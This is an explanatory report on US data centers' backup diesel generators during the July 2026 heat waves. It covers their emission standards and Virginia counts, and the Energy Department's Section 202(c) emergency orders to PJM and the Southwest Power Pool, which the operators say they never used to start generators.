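# Emissions and air quality when US data centers ran on backup generators in July 2026

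## Backup generators: what they emit and when they may run

During the heat of July 2026, emergency orders from the US Department of Energy allowed two grid operators to call on data centers' backup generators, but both operators said they never did. Generators still ran that month because some data centers were paid to cut their grid use, one site lost power, and many data centers disconnected from the grid at once.

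A backup generator here means an engine at a customer's site, usually diesel, that powers the site when grid power fails or the site stops drawing it. The two grid operators are PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., and the Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid through the central United States with a newer western section. All three July events took place in Northern Virginia, which is in PJM's territory.

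### How backup power works

Servers fail almost at once when they lose power, but a large diesel engine needs several seconds, often around ten, to start, reach speed and take up load. Batteries between the incoming supply and the servers cover this gap, with enough charge for a few minutes. When the grid supply fails, or its voltage strays too far from normal, the batteries power the servers while a controller starts the engines. A transfer switch then moves the building from the grid to the generators, and back once the grid supply has been steady for a while. Operators store diesel on site, so the generators do not depend on a pipeline that might fail in the same storm.

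The switch works the same way whatever the cause of the interruption, and PJM's emergency plans relied on this. When PJM (2026) asked the Energy Department for an earlier order in May, it wanted utilities to be free to disconnect data centers from the grid so that the sites would transfer automatically to their own generators. A generator used this way normally powers only its own building, and it helps the grid only by removing that building's demand.

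Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues and enforces the state's air permits, describes most data centers as working in an "n+2" mode, meaning that a building that needs n generators to carry its load has two more in case some fail to start. Main (2026), a columnist on Virginia energy policy, puts the redundancy at two to three levels in *VA DEQ*, citing DEQ guidance from January 2025. A site's total generator capacity is therefore higher than the power its generators would supply in an outage, and estimates that assume every engine runs at full output overstate the pollution.

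Vantage Data Centers applied in 2023 to install forty large emergency diesel generators, of 2,750 kilowatts each, at one site in Sterling, according to Virginia DEQ (2026). Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* reports a count of almost 40 diesel generators attached to a single building on a Digital Realty campus a few miles from Ashburn. A Digital Realty spokesman said they were only for backup power and occasional testing.

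### How many generators there are

No public register lists every data center generator in the country. The figure most often quoted, 35 gigawatts of backup generation nationwide, is an Energy Department estimate from a press release of 18 May, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). It is probably not a total for data center diesel generators, because the department's orders also use "backup generation" for batteries and for equipment at other large industrial and commercial customers.

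Virginia has better records, because each site needs an air permit, but the published counts still disagree:

- In December 2025, Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* gave about 9,000 generators for the state, with about 4,700 of them in Loudoun County.
- In January 2026, Main gave more than 4,000 for Northern Virginia alone, with a combined capacity of over 11 gigawatts.
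- In May 2026 a count of 10,500 diesel generators appeared in press summaries that Ground News' *As data centers boom, Virginians breathe the exhaust of 10,000 diesel generators* collected. The likely basis is a Washington Post analysis of emissions permits, which Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026) described a few days later.
- On 1 July 2026, Wittenberg and Storrow (2026), in *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid*, reported that regulators had permitted more than 8,000 diesel generators at data centers "in recent years", from DEQ data.
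- In August 2026, Virginia Conservation Network's *Data Center Siting & Transparency* put the number of backup generators with air permits at over 13,000, also from DEQ records.

Growth explains some of the spread, but not why the July figure is lower than the May one. The counts seem to differ in what they include. A count of permits from "recent years" leaves out older engines, while a count of all permits includes permitted engines that companies have not yet installed. A range of 8,000 to 10,500 is reasonable for the state in July 2026, though the number of permitted engines may be higher, based on the August count. The sources agree more closely on location. In *Mapped*, Roeder (2026) reviewed nearly 200 Virginia air permits and found that close to half of the generators were in Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn and Sterling.

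Main's two figures imply an average of about 2.75 megawatts per engine, the same size as the Vantage sets. At that size, Virginia's 9,000 engines would total nearly 25 gigawatts, an implausibly large share of the federal estimate of 35 gigawatts for the whole country if both numbers measure the same thing. The federal estimate is rough and could exclude spare engines, or the engines elsewhere in Virginia could be smaller.

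### What the exhaust contains

The generator pollutants that matter most here are nitrogen oxides (NOx), fine particles (PM2.5) and carbon monoxide. NOx forms when the heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air react. It irritates the lungs and contributes to ozone and fine particles. PM2.5 consists of airborne particles 2.5 micrometers or less in diameter, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Nearly all diesel soot is this small. Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns incompletely. It reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, but outdoors it disperses fast enough to be mainly a concern close to the source.

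The harm a kilogram of NOx can do depends on the weather. Ozone forms in the air when NOx and organic vapors react in sunlight, and heat speeds up the reactions. On hot days with little wind, these pollutants also stay near the ground. The same days increase demand for air conditioning and strain the grid, so grid operators are most likely to want generators when the exhaust tends to build up and form more ozone. Northern Virginia already fails to meet the federal ozone standard, and the DEQ document on Vantage places the Sterling site in an ozone "non-attainment" area.

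Fresh diesel exhaust contains a lot of nitric oxide, which destroys ozone close to the engine. The exhaust helps form ozone later and farther away, over hours of sunshine, so exhaust released in the morning has more chance to add to that afternoon's ozone than exhaust released after sunset. The main pollutants for people next door to a generator are nitrogen dioxide and soot, while the ozone affects the wider region.

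A third of Virginia's data centers stand within 500 feet of homes or schools, according to state auditors cited by Wittenberg and Storrow. Across the region, however, data centers produce a very small but growing share of emissions of all three pollutants, still far less than cars, according to Main, who draws on research led by Damian Pitt at Virginia Commonwealth University.

### Tier 2 and Tier 4

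The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission standards for diesel engines in numbered tiers. It first wrote them for mobile machinery such as excavators and later applied the same tiers to stationary engines. Tier 2 and Tier 4 are the relevant ones for data center engines. Both limit how many grams of each pollutant an engine may emit per kilowatt-hour of work.

For engines above 900 kilowatts, EPA's *Nonroad Compression-Ignition Engines* (2016) lists a Tier 2 limit of 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour for NOx and hydrocarbons together. The Tier 4 limit for generator sets is 0.67 grams for NOx alone, with a separate 0.19 grams for hydrocarbons. To turn a limit into an hourly quantity, multiply it by the engine's power. A 2.5-megawatt engine at full load does 2,500 kilowatt-hours of work in an hour, so:

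- at the Tier 2 limit, 6.4 × 2,500 = 16,000 grams, or 16 kilograms of NOx and hydrocarbons an hour;
- at the Tier 4 limit, 0.67 × 2,500 = 1,675 grams, or about 1.7 kilograms of NOx an hour.

The second figure leaves out hydrocarbons, so it slightly overstates Tier 4's advantage. Including them raises the Tier 4 engine's allowance to about 2.2 kilograms, roughly a seventh of the Tier 2 amount. The same calculation works for the other pollutants.

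| Pollutant | Tier 2 limit (g/kWh) | Tier 4 limit, generator sets (g/kWh) | 2.5 MW engine at Tier 2 limit (kg per hour) | 2.5 MW engine at Tier 4 limit (kg per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOx plus hydrocarbons | 6.4 | 0.86 (0.67 + 0.19) | 16 | 2.2 |
| Particulate matter | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Switching from Tier 2 to Tier 4 engines would steeply cut the permitted soot and NOx emissions, but the carbon monoxide limit is the same in both tiers.

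These figures are certification limits, not measurements. A manufacturer runs an engine on a test stand at a set of fixed loads, and the average of the results must be under the limit. An engine in use may emit more or less than that average at a particular load. The gap can be wide for Tier 2 engines because the old standard, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Appendix I to Part 1039 Summary of Previous Emission Standards* (2023), applied only to steady running in the laboratory and set no ceiling for other conditions. The 16 kilograms is therefore a fair benchmark for a Tier 2 engine at full load, but an individual engine could exceed it without violating the standard.

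Under the current Tier 4 rule, in eCFR's *What exhaust emission standards must my engines meet* (2026), an engine certified to the NOx limit of 0.67 grams per kilowatt-hour may not exceed one and a half times that figure, about 1 gram, across a broader range of conditions. The rule also lets manufacturers average across their products, so some generator sets may be certified at up to 1.07 grams if others emit less. Even at that level, a 2.5-megawatt engine would emit about 2.7 kilograms of NOx an hour.

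Most Tier 4 engines reach these levels with exhaust treatment. The usual method for NOx is selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution into the exhaust and uses a catalyst to turn the NOx into nitrogen and water. The catalyst has to be hot to work, so a Tier 4 engine may emit much more NOx than its certificate suggests during the first minutes after a cold start or in a short test at low load. This makes little difference over a run of many hours.

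Grid power is cleaner per kilowatt-hour than either kind of engine. US power plants emit very roughly a quarter of a gram of NOx per kilowatt-hour on average, because nuclear, wind and solar plants emit none and many large fossil plants treat their exhaust. A Tier 2 diesel generator at its emission limit emits about 25 times as much, and a Tier 4 generator two to three times as much. On a hot evening when demand peaks, the difference is probably smaller, though still large for Tier 2. The last plants to start are often old gas or oil turbines with few emission controls, and these can reduce their output when a data center leaves the grid. Power plants also tend to release their emissions from tall stacks some way from houses, while a data center's generators release theirs from short stacks beside the building.

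### What makes an engine an "emergency" engine

The dirtier of the two standards is the common one because of how federal law classifies the engines. Under eCFR's *Standards of Performance for Stationary Compression Ignition Internal Combustion Engines* (2026), a large new generator that may run at any time has to meet Tier 4. An emergency engine of the same size has to meet only Tier 2, a standard that dates from the 2006 model year. The reasoning is that an engine that hardly ever runs does little harm, so costly exhaust treatment would buy little clean air. In exchange the owner accepts limits on when the engine may run:

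- In an emergency, such as the loss of the site's grid supply, there is no limit on hours.
- For maintenance and readiness tests, the engine may run for up to 100 hours in a calendar year.
- Up to 50 of those 100 hours may go to other, non-emergency running. With a narrow exception for local grid trouble, the owner may not use them to earn money from the grid.

An engine that runs outside these limits legally loses its emergency status and must meet the requirements for non-emergency engines, which a Tier 2 engine without added controls generally cannot do. EPA treats running under the Energy Department's 2026 orders as emergency use, so those hours would not have counted toward the 50 hours.

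The July fleet consisted mostly of emergency generators. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, said about 8,000 of the state's 9,000 generators were Tier 2, according to the Inside Climate News story republished by Royal Examiner. Some operators have begun to add Tier 4 engines that may run outside emergencies. Main takes this as a sign that they expect to burn a lot more diesel, either because they foresee more outages or because they want to run generators at other times. Both explanations are inferences from permits, and operators may have simpler motives, such as fitting more engines under a site's annual emissions cap.

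Permit writers often assume that an emergency generator runs 500 hours a year when they estimate the most it might emit. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* repeats this default from a 1995 memo. For the 2.5-megawatt Tier 2 engine above, this assumption gives 8 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons a year. The 500 hours represent a bad year for planning purposes and do not limit how long an engine may run. In a normal year, most running is for tests.

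Owners do not have to measure the exhaust of these engines in everyday use. They comply by buying a certified engine, maintaining it as the manufacturer instructs and, for emergency engines below the Tier 4 standard, fitting an hour meter that cannot be reset. Anyone who wants to know a generator's emissions on a given day usually has to estimate them from its running hours, its load and an assumed emission rate. People outside the company often do not know the load, and without it the estimate can easily be off by half.

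### Grid alerts and demand response

PJM forecasts demand, decides which power plants run and balances supply and demand from moment to moment, but it does not own the plants. When it runs short, it follows a national scale of Energy Emergency Alerts. At level 1, all available supply is already in use or committed, and the operator is worried about its reserves. At level 2, it can no longer meet expected demand without help from customers, so it asks the public to save power and calls on those who have agreed to cut back. At level 3, it is cutting off customers or is about to. An operator may skip levels if conditions worsen quickly.

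The July orders tied the use of backup generators to the top of this scale. Under the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), signed on 3 July, PJM could direct them to run only as a last resort before a level 3 alert, or during one. Such an order changes what the operator may do but does not itself start any generators. The operator may warn sites to be ready and may then direct them to switch to backup power, and only then do generators start because of the order. Generators can also start without an order, as they do whenever a site loses power.

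Demand response starts earlier, under contracts that pay customers to use less grid power when the operator asks. For the grid, this can be cheaper than building plants that would run only a few hours a year, as EPA (2025) noted in a memo on backup engines. A factory might stop a production line, while a data center can postpone some of its computing or keep every server running on its generators. The grid operator sees the same drop in demand either way, but only running the generators produces diesel exhaust. Federal limits on emergency engines keep most data center generators out of these programs unless the owner reclassifies them as non-emergency engines and meets the stricter standard, according to an industry analysis reported by Utility Dive.

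## The Energy Department's orders and what they waived

The Energy Department issued the July orders under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 provision that lets the Energy Secretary require almost any temporary change in how the US power system runs. Since 2015, the provision has also protected companies that break environmental rules to obey such an order. The protection covers only what an order requires, so a data center that started its generators for any other reason in July still had to follow its ordinary permit.

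### How Section 202(c) works

The Energy Secretary decides whether an emergency exists. Qualifying causes include war, a sudden increase in demand, and a shortage of electricity, of power plants and lines, or of the fuel and water that plants need. The statute also includes "other causes", which gives the Secretary broad discretion. Grid operators usually request these orders, but the Secretary can issue them without a request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

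In an emergency, the Secretary may require temporary connections between power systems and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" will best meet the emergency. In a typical order, the Secretary names a set of power plants and lets the grid operator decide when to run them.

Until 2015 the law did not specify what should happen when a company could obey an order only by violating a pollution permit. Congress then added four rules:

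- If an action is necessary to comply with an order, it "shall not be considered a violation" of federal, state or local environmental law. The company faces no civil or criminal liability for it, and private groups cannot sue over it.
- An order that may conflict with environmental law can apply "only during hours necessary to meet the emergency and serve the public interest".
- The Secretary must keep such an order consistent with environmental law as far as practicable, and must minimize the environmental harm.
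- The order can last at most 90 days. The Secretary may renew it for further periods of up to 90 days while the emergency requires it, and the law sets no maximum number of renewals.

The department used Section 202(c) for 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them weather emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The shortest order, during a Texas heat wave in September 2023, applied for four hours on each of two days. Renewed orders let two coal units in Virginia run when needed, in violation of mercury limits, from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission line. Under the department's 1981 regulations, a utility may rely on the authority in an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

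From 2000 to 2024, every Energy Department order either directed power plants to run or connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. None covered the generators that customers keep for their own use.

### From the January letter to the May order

In response to Winter Storm Fern, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators nationwide on 22 January 2026 that he would issue orders directing backup generators to run in emergencies. He would do so only if the operator had run short of generators on the grid and the backup generators did not serve critical facilities. The Congressional Research Service calls this a seemingly new use of the law.

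ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, responded to the letter two days later with the first request (ERCOT, *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026). Wright granted it the same day. PJM and Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas received similar orders on 26 January, and three Florida utilities did on 31 January. The department issued 20 orders for the storm, counting extensions. Most were what this report calls emissions-limit orders, which let listed power plants exceed the limits in their permits, and the rest were backup generation orders.

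Florida is the only place where the Department of Energy has reported that backup generators ran under these orders. Its press release of 18 May said that backup generation "was used in February", when three of its emergency orders were in force there. It did not say how many engines ran, who owned them or whether any belonged to data centers. The Florida orders also seem to have worked differently from those in Texas, PJM and the Carolinas, where a level 3 grid alert was a condition. The department's summaries for two of the three Florida utilities do not mention that alert, and they describe backup units running at full output despite permit limits.

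PJM never expected to need its January order, but it wrote a procedure for using it. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) sets out the sequence for a general shortage of power:

1. PJM declares a level 1 alert, normally a day ahead, and tells the Energy Department.
2. It calls on demand response, asks the public to save power and declares level 2.
3. It brings on every remaining resource except a voltage reduction, which trims demand slightly across the grid and which PJM holds in reserve.
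4. It sends the transmission companies a warning that it may need backup generators.
5. It sends them an "action", and they and the local utilities ask data centers to switch over.
6. Once the transmission companies report that they have tried to reach the data centers, PJM declares level 3 and warns that it may have to cut off customers.

The fifth step is the only one in which PJM directs the generators to run. PJM encouraged data centers to watch its public alerts because levels 2 and 3 can follow quickly once it has used its demand response. It also said that a direction would be binding, because the order "requires the operation" of these generators. If it never gave a direction, it said, it would have nothing to report to the department.

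Wright signed another backup generation order for PJM on 18 May, during unusual heat at a time of year when many power plants are offline for maintenance. PJM expected less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves at that day's peak, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). Part of PJM's request would have applied during any grid emergency alert, regional or local, but Wright kept the level 3 condition from January. The order expired on 20 May.

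The Department of Energy's January order, *Order No. 202-26-06* (2026), specified that owners still had to pay any emissions fees and buy any offsets or allowances that running their generators required. The May and 3 July orders omit that sentence. The omission probably did not create a new exemption, because the statute excuses a violation that an order makes necessary, and an order to run an engine for an evening does not prevent its owner from paying a fee afterwards.

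### The order of 30 June and its extension

PJM applied for its next backup generation order on 27 June, with peaks of about 160 gigawatts forecast for 1 July and 163 gigawatts for 2 July. The request concerned "large loads", which PJM defined as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). Wright signed Order No. 202-26-33 on 30 June, and it took effect at 11:59 p.m. On 3 July PJM asked him to extend it through 6 July, and he extended it through 7 July with Order No. 202-26-33A.

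The original order had the same trigger as the extension and covered the same equipment, as The Energy Mag describes it. The May order and the extension also match almost word for word in their operative paragraphs, so the order of 30 June very likely had the same terms throughout. The Department of Energy set them out in the extension in ten lettered paragraphs:

- A: PJM may direct backup generators to run "as a last resort before declaring" a level 3 alert, or during one. Batteries and other on-site power sources count as well as engines.
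- B: The generators must run when PJM directs them to. After the emergency they get enough time for an orderly shutdown.
- C: The order does not apply to generators that serve a critical need. The examples are defense and homeland security sites, first responders, air traffic control, hospitals, 911 call centers, water and wastewater plants, and natural gas pipelines and gathering systems.
- D: To limit environmental harm, generators may run only at the times and in the manner that PJM determines.
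- E: Owners must still meet "ancillary environmental requirements", such as monitoring, reporting and record-keeping, "to the maximum extent feasible" in the emergency.
- F: PJM must notify the department within one day of directing any generators to run, with a list of every one. It must supply further information on environmental effects if the department asks.
- G: Companies that need changes to their rates or terms of service must file them with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power. Owners can seek to recover their costs.
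- H: The generators must comply with ordinary federal, state and local law once the order expires.
- I: A generator subject to the order does not count as a capacity resource, meaning a supply that PJM relies on, and pays for, in its long-term planning.
- J: The order runs from 11:59 p.m. on 3 July to 11:59 p.m. on 7 July.

Paragraph B applies only when PJM gives a direction, because it refers back to paragraph A. Read alone, it could seem to require every backup generator in 13 states to start at once.

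Paragraph D is the order's main environmental safeguard, and it relies entirely on PJM's judgment about the grid. Wright set no limit on the hours a generator could run. He did not tell PJM to call on the cleaner Tier 4 engines before the Tier 2 ones, or to spare sites near homes and schools. PJM would have had trouble following such instructions because it works through utilities and its procedure sorts data centers by the relief they offer the grid, not by their emissions.

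The reporting duty in paragraph F is also limited. If PJM directed generators to run, it had to submit a list of them by the next day, but it had to report running hours, fuel use or emissions only if the department asked. If it directed none to run, it did not have to submit a list.

### What the law waived, and for whom

The extension lists no permit limits that data centers could ignore. Wright did not suspend the federal engine standards, the 50-hour allowance for non-emergency running or any state permit. The word "waivers" appears once in the ten paragraphs, and it refers to electricity rates.

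Any relief from pollution limits comes from the 2015 amendment. It applies only if an order is in force, PJM has reached level 3 or is about to, and PJM directs the generators to run. Even then, it covers a site only for limits the site breaks because it followed that direction. If PJM goes no further than a warning, the site's permit applies in full.

Suppose a permit allows a generator to run for 100 hours in any 12 months, and it has already run for 95. If PJM directs the site to run for 12 more hours, the amendment means the seven hours over the limit are not a violation. If the site runs for those 12 hours because a demand response program pays it to, the amendment does not cover the excess, even if an emergency order is in force that day. A site that loses grid power can start its engines without the amendment because federal rules already treat an outage as an emergency, though state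 permit limits may still apply.

In January, it was unclear whether hours run under an order would count against a site's annual allowance. NRG Energy, which owns power plants, asked the department about limits that apply over a rolling 12 months. In the Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026), dated 4 February, Wright confirmed that emissions, running hours and fuel burned to comply with an order do not count toward such limits. The generator in the example above would therefore still have five hours left after its 12-hour run. Wright applied this reading to the January orders for both backup generation and power plants.

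The July orders for the Southwest Power Pool repeat the rule for backup generators, but PJM's extension of 3 July does not mention it. The omission probably made no difference, because in February Wright was interpreting the statute rather than the wording of any one order.

It is less clear whether the statute protects a data center that starts its engines early, when PJM has only issued a warning. The statute covers actions that a company takes "to voluntarily comply" with an order, but those actions must be necessary for compliance. Before PJM directs anyone to run, there is nothing to comply with, so a cautious operator would wait for that direction.

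Power plants had broader relief. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-32 Regarding Specified Resources* (2026), which Wright also signed on 30 June, names the limits that PJM expected plants might exceed, including those on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, ammonia and other air pollutants, as well as wastewater and the amount of fuel a plant may burn. PJM could run the listed plants whenever it needed them to meet demand, without first approaching level 3. It could add plants by notifying the department, which could object. PJM had to report each day which units had relied on the order, and these reports identify the power plants that ran beyond their limits in the first heat wave.

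### The July orders

Wright signed eight orders for the heat of July 2026, two of them on June 30. The table is based on the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and the orders themselves. It leaves out longer orders that kept particular power plants available through the summer, such as one for a coal plant in Michigan.

| Signed | Order no. | Recipient | In force (Eastern time unless noted) | Backup generators | Power plants |
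|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 202-26-32 | PJM | 11:59 p.m. 30 June to 11:59 p.m. 3 July | No | Yes |
| 30 June | 202-26-33 | PJM | 11:59 p.m. 30 June to 11:59 p.m. 3 July | Yes | No |
| 2 July | 202-26-32A (extension) | PJM | From signing to 11:59 p.m. 6 July | No | Yes |
| 2 July | 202-26-34 | Duke Energy, Carolinas | From signing to 10 p.m. 6 July | No | Yes |
| 3 July | 202-26-33A (extension) | PJM | 11:59 p.m. 3 July to 11:59 p.m. 7 July | Yes | No |
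| 14 July | 202-26-35 | PJM | 11:59 p.m. 14 July to 11:59 p.m. 21 July | Yes | Yes |
| 20 July | 202-26-36 | Southwest Power Pool, western section | From signing to 11:59 p.m. 21 July | Yes | Yes |
| 26 July | 202-26-37 | Southwest Power Pool, both sections | 12:22 p.m. 26 July to 11:59 p.m. 3 August (Central time) | Yes | Yes |

PJM had authority over backup generators for 14 days, from 1 to 7 July and from 15 to 21 July. An order was in force on 3 July, when one company ran generators for demand response, and on 16 and 17 July, when another site lost power. Neither company ran its generators because of the order. PJM's last July order expired the night before many Northern Virginia data centers left the grid together on 22 July.

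Judging by PJM's requests, the Southwest Power Pool was closer to an emergency than PJM was. It had already declared a level 3 alert on 20 July when Wright signed its first order, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-36* (2026). The second order, *Southwest Power Pool, Inc. Order No. 202-26-37* (2026), followed a verbal request and cites a forecast of more hot weather through 3 August and the risk of high demand, low wind and solar output, and plant failures. On 3 August Wright extended that order to 10 August.

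Duke Energy could call on customers' generators in the Carolinas in January but not in July. It asked for that authority again in September, and its request included "large non-essential customer-owned backup generators", according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-43* (2026).

Published counts of the orders differ, mostly because sources count different things. The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, reported two orders on 30 June, while The Energy Mag's story that week covered only the backup generation order. Both are correct. The Southwest Power Pool's first order can appear under two dates because Wright signed it on 20 July and the Department of Energy announced it the next day in *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026). The Congressional Research Service lists events, so it groups the eight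 orders in the table into five heat waves.

The Congressional Research Service counts seven summer orders for backup generators, but the department's list has ten between 30 June and 18 September, or eight without the two extensions. The difference is hard to explain because the service does not name its seven. It may have left out PJM's order of 17 September, which its table of events classes as a response to a shortage of power plants rather than a heat wave. The count for July is clearer. Five orders covered backup generators that month, and Wright signed four of them in July.

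### The September ruling on a Michigan coal plant

In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down one of Wright's orders for the first time. The case concerned J.H. Campbell, a 1,560-megawatt coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, which Consumers Energy, its owner, had planned to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, Wright ordered the plant to stay available, and he has renewed the requirement ever since. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several public interest groups challenged the first order, according to the trade magazine POWER.

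The D.C. Circuit held that Section 202(c) applies only to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular", according to the Congressional Research Service. The planned closing of a power plant does not qualify, because the Federal Power Act leaves such decisions to state utility regulators. The regional grid operator does not appear to have asked for the order, and it had not identified a reliability risk when it approved the closing.

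The July orders seem much more likely to pass this test. The grid operators asked for them and were worried about demand within hours or days. It is also easy to show why power plants needed the department "in particular", since PJM cannot excuse a plant from its pollution permit and only a Section 202(c) order could do so across 13 states overnight.

This last point is slightly weaker for backup generators. A state regulator or a utility could require data centers, as a condition of service, to switch to their own power in a shortage, so PJM would not need the Energy Secretary to compel them. But such terms take months to write, and PJM could not have obtained them between its request on 27 June and the heat of 1 July. The argument would be stronger against orders in later summers, if states and utilities have had time to act and have not.

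Repeated use of these orders may become a legal problem. Wright signed nine backup generation orders for PJM between January and October 2026, including two extensions. In several of them he cited the growth of data centers and the closing of power plants, which are long-term trends. A challenger could cite the department's own 1981 regulations and argue that an emergency that returns with every spell of extreme weather is a planning failure. The January order is the most vulnerable to challenge because Wright found an emergency "this winter across the continental United States". A court would probably accept the July orders, which cover specific days of forecast heat.

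The court may never have to decide, because the Michigan case took about 16 months from the first order to the ruling, while the longest July order for PJM lasted seven days. Challengers would also have to show that an order harmed them, which is difficult if the operator never used it to start a generator. The ruling has not ended such orders even for coal plants. On 13 November Wright issued a new order for the Campbell plant, which runs to 12 February 2027. In its summary, the Department of Energy now refers to running the plant "only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency". That phrase comes from the 2015 amendment and was not in the department's August summary.

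Two bills in Congress would narrow the law, but neither is aimed at orders like those of July. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act (S. 4337) would let the Secretary delay a plant's closing only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. It would require the department to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. The Energy Bills Relief Act (H.R. 7977) would limit the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, apply the 90-day limit to every order, and require companies' compliance costs to be public. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, neither bill would require anyone to publish how long backup generators ran or what they emitted.

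## The heat wave of 1–5 July: which generators ran under the orders

PJM came closest to using its authority over backup generators on 2 July, when it warned data centers and other large customers that they might have to leave the grid. It never directed them to switch to their generators. As far as public records show, only power plants ran under the orders during this heat wave, and 17 of them exceeded limits in their permits.

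### The evening of 2 July

Temperatures reached 102°F in Philadelphia and 101°F in Washington. *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a review by PJM's senior manager of dispatch, reports that demand on PJM's grid peaked at 162,713 megawatts at 5:55 p.m. PJM estimates that without demand response the peak would have been 168,158 megawatts, breaking the record of 165,563 megawatts set in August 2006.

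The record is preliminary because the estimate includes about 6,113 megawatts of demand response that PJM had not yet measured. The companies that manage these customers expected to deliver that amount and had until 14 September to submit meter data, according to *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026). If customers actually cut their use by less than about 3,500 megawatts, the 2006 record stands.

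Many power plants were out of service. Hanson, in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, puts forced outages on 2 July at 18,100 megawatts, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800. Hanson writes for ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's territory. Dajewski gives 18,363 megawatts at the peak, about 3,500 more than at the previous day's peak. Some of the plants failed late in the afternoon, as demand neared its maximum.

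The log of July operations by PJM (2026) shows how quickly the situation worsened after 5 p.m.:

- 11:30 a.m.: PJM began calling on demand response, starting with customers that needed two hours' notice.
- 5:00 p.m.: It declared a level 2 alert and called on the last group of demand response customers.
- 5:18 p.m.: It declared a maximum generation emergency in the mid-Atlantic and Dominion regions.
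- 5:32 p.m.: It issued the backup generator warning for the same regions.
- 5:36 p.m.: It told power plants around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area to start every available unit and run at full output.
- 8:20 p.m.: It ended the backup generator warning.
- 9:00 p.m.: It ended the level 2 alert.

Part of the problem was that the lines carrying power into three utility zones were close to their limits: BGE around Baltimore, Pepco in Washington and its Maryland suburbs, and Dominion in much of Virginia. If such lines carry too much, the voltage at the receiving end can collapse. Spare power plants in Illinois are little help then, so PJM needed either more generation or less demand inside the three zones. Northern Virginia's data centers are a large source of demand in those zones.

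The strain continued after demand peaked. At 5:55 p.m. wind and solar were supplying nearly 14,000 megawatts, which left about 149,000 for other sources. As solar output fell, those sources had to supply more, reaching 153,498 megawatts, even though customers were using less power. This probably explains why PJM kept the warning in place for almost three hours.

The warning meant that large customers had to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes if PJM issued an "action", its term for a direction to switch. PJM said afterwards that the action "was not needed and was never issued" (Micek 2026, S&P Global). According to the log, the warning covered the whole mid-Atlantic region as well as Dominion, although accounts of the evening usually place it only in the BGE, Pepco and Dominion zones, where the problems were.

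PJM issued a second warning, for Dominion's zone alone, that lasted from 5:22 to 7:50 p.m. on 3 July. It has had much less coverage, although the zone includes the country's largest cluster of data centers. It also ended without a direction to switch to backup generators.

The evidence conflicts on how close PJM came to giving that direction. According to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), PJM reported when it asked for an extension on 3 July that conditions the evening before had "nearly compelled" it to use the generators. PJM had a reason to stress the danger, since it was asking to keep the authority. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM’s Excuses Did Not* (2026) calculates that PJM had roughly 6,500 megawatts more in reserve than it required during the hottest hours of 2 July, and that reserves were 55% above the requirement at the tightest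 point. The association, whose members pay PJM's prices, was arguing that PJM exaggerates shortages.

Both accounts could be right. Reserves could have been ample across the 13 states while power was short around Washington, if the lines into the area were full. The reserves also depended on thousands of megawatts of demand response. The log partly supports PJM's account, because it shows that PJM had used nearly every other measure in the three zones by 5:36 p.m., but it does not show how much spare capacity remained on the lines.

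If PJM had directed data centers to move one gigawatt of demand to Tier 2 diesel generators for the 2.8 hours of the first warning, the engines would have generated 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. At the Tier 2 limit of 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would have emitted about 18 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons, on an evening when the heat favored ozone formation.

### How many data center generators ran under the order

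According to the grid operators, no backup generators ran under the orders. PJM spokesperson Jeffrey Shields said that PJM did not use the authority during the early July heat wave (Storrow, 2026, *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*). Later in the month, PJM said that it had not required any data center or other large power user to move to backup generation (Hoplamazian, *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders*). All of PJM's July orders had expired by then, so this statement covers the whole month.

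The Southwest Power Pool told Hoplamazian that it had not used its authority either, despite its level 3 alert on 20 July. It said this in the last week of July, while its second order was still in force, so its statement does not cover that order's final days.

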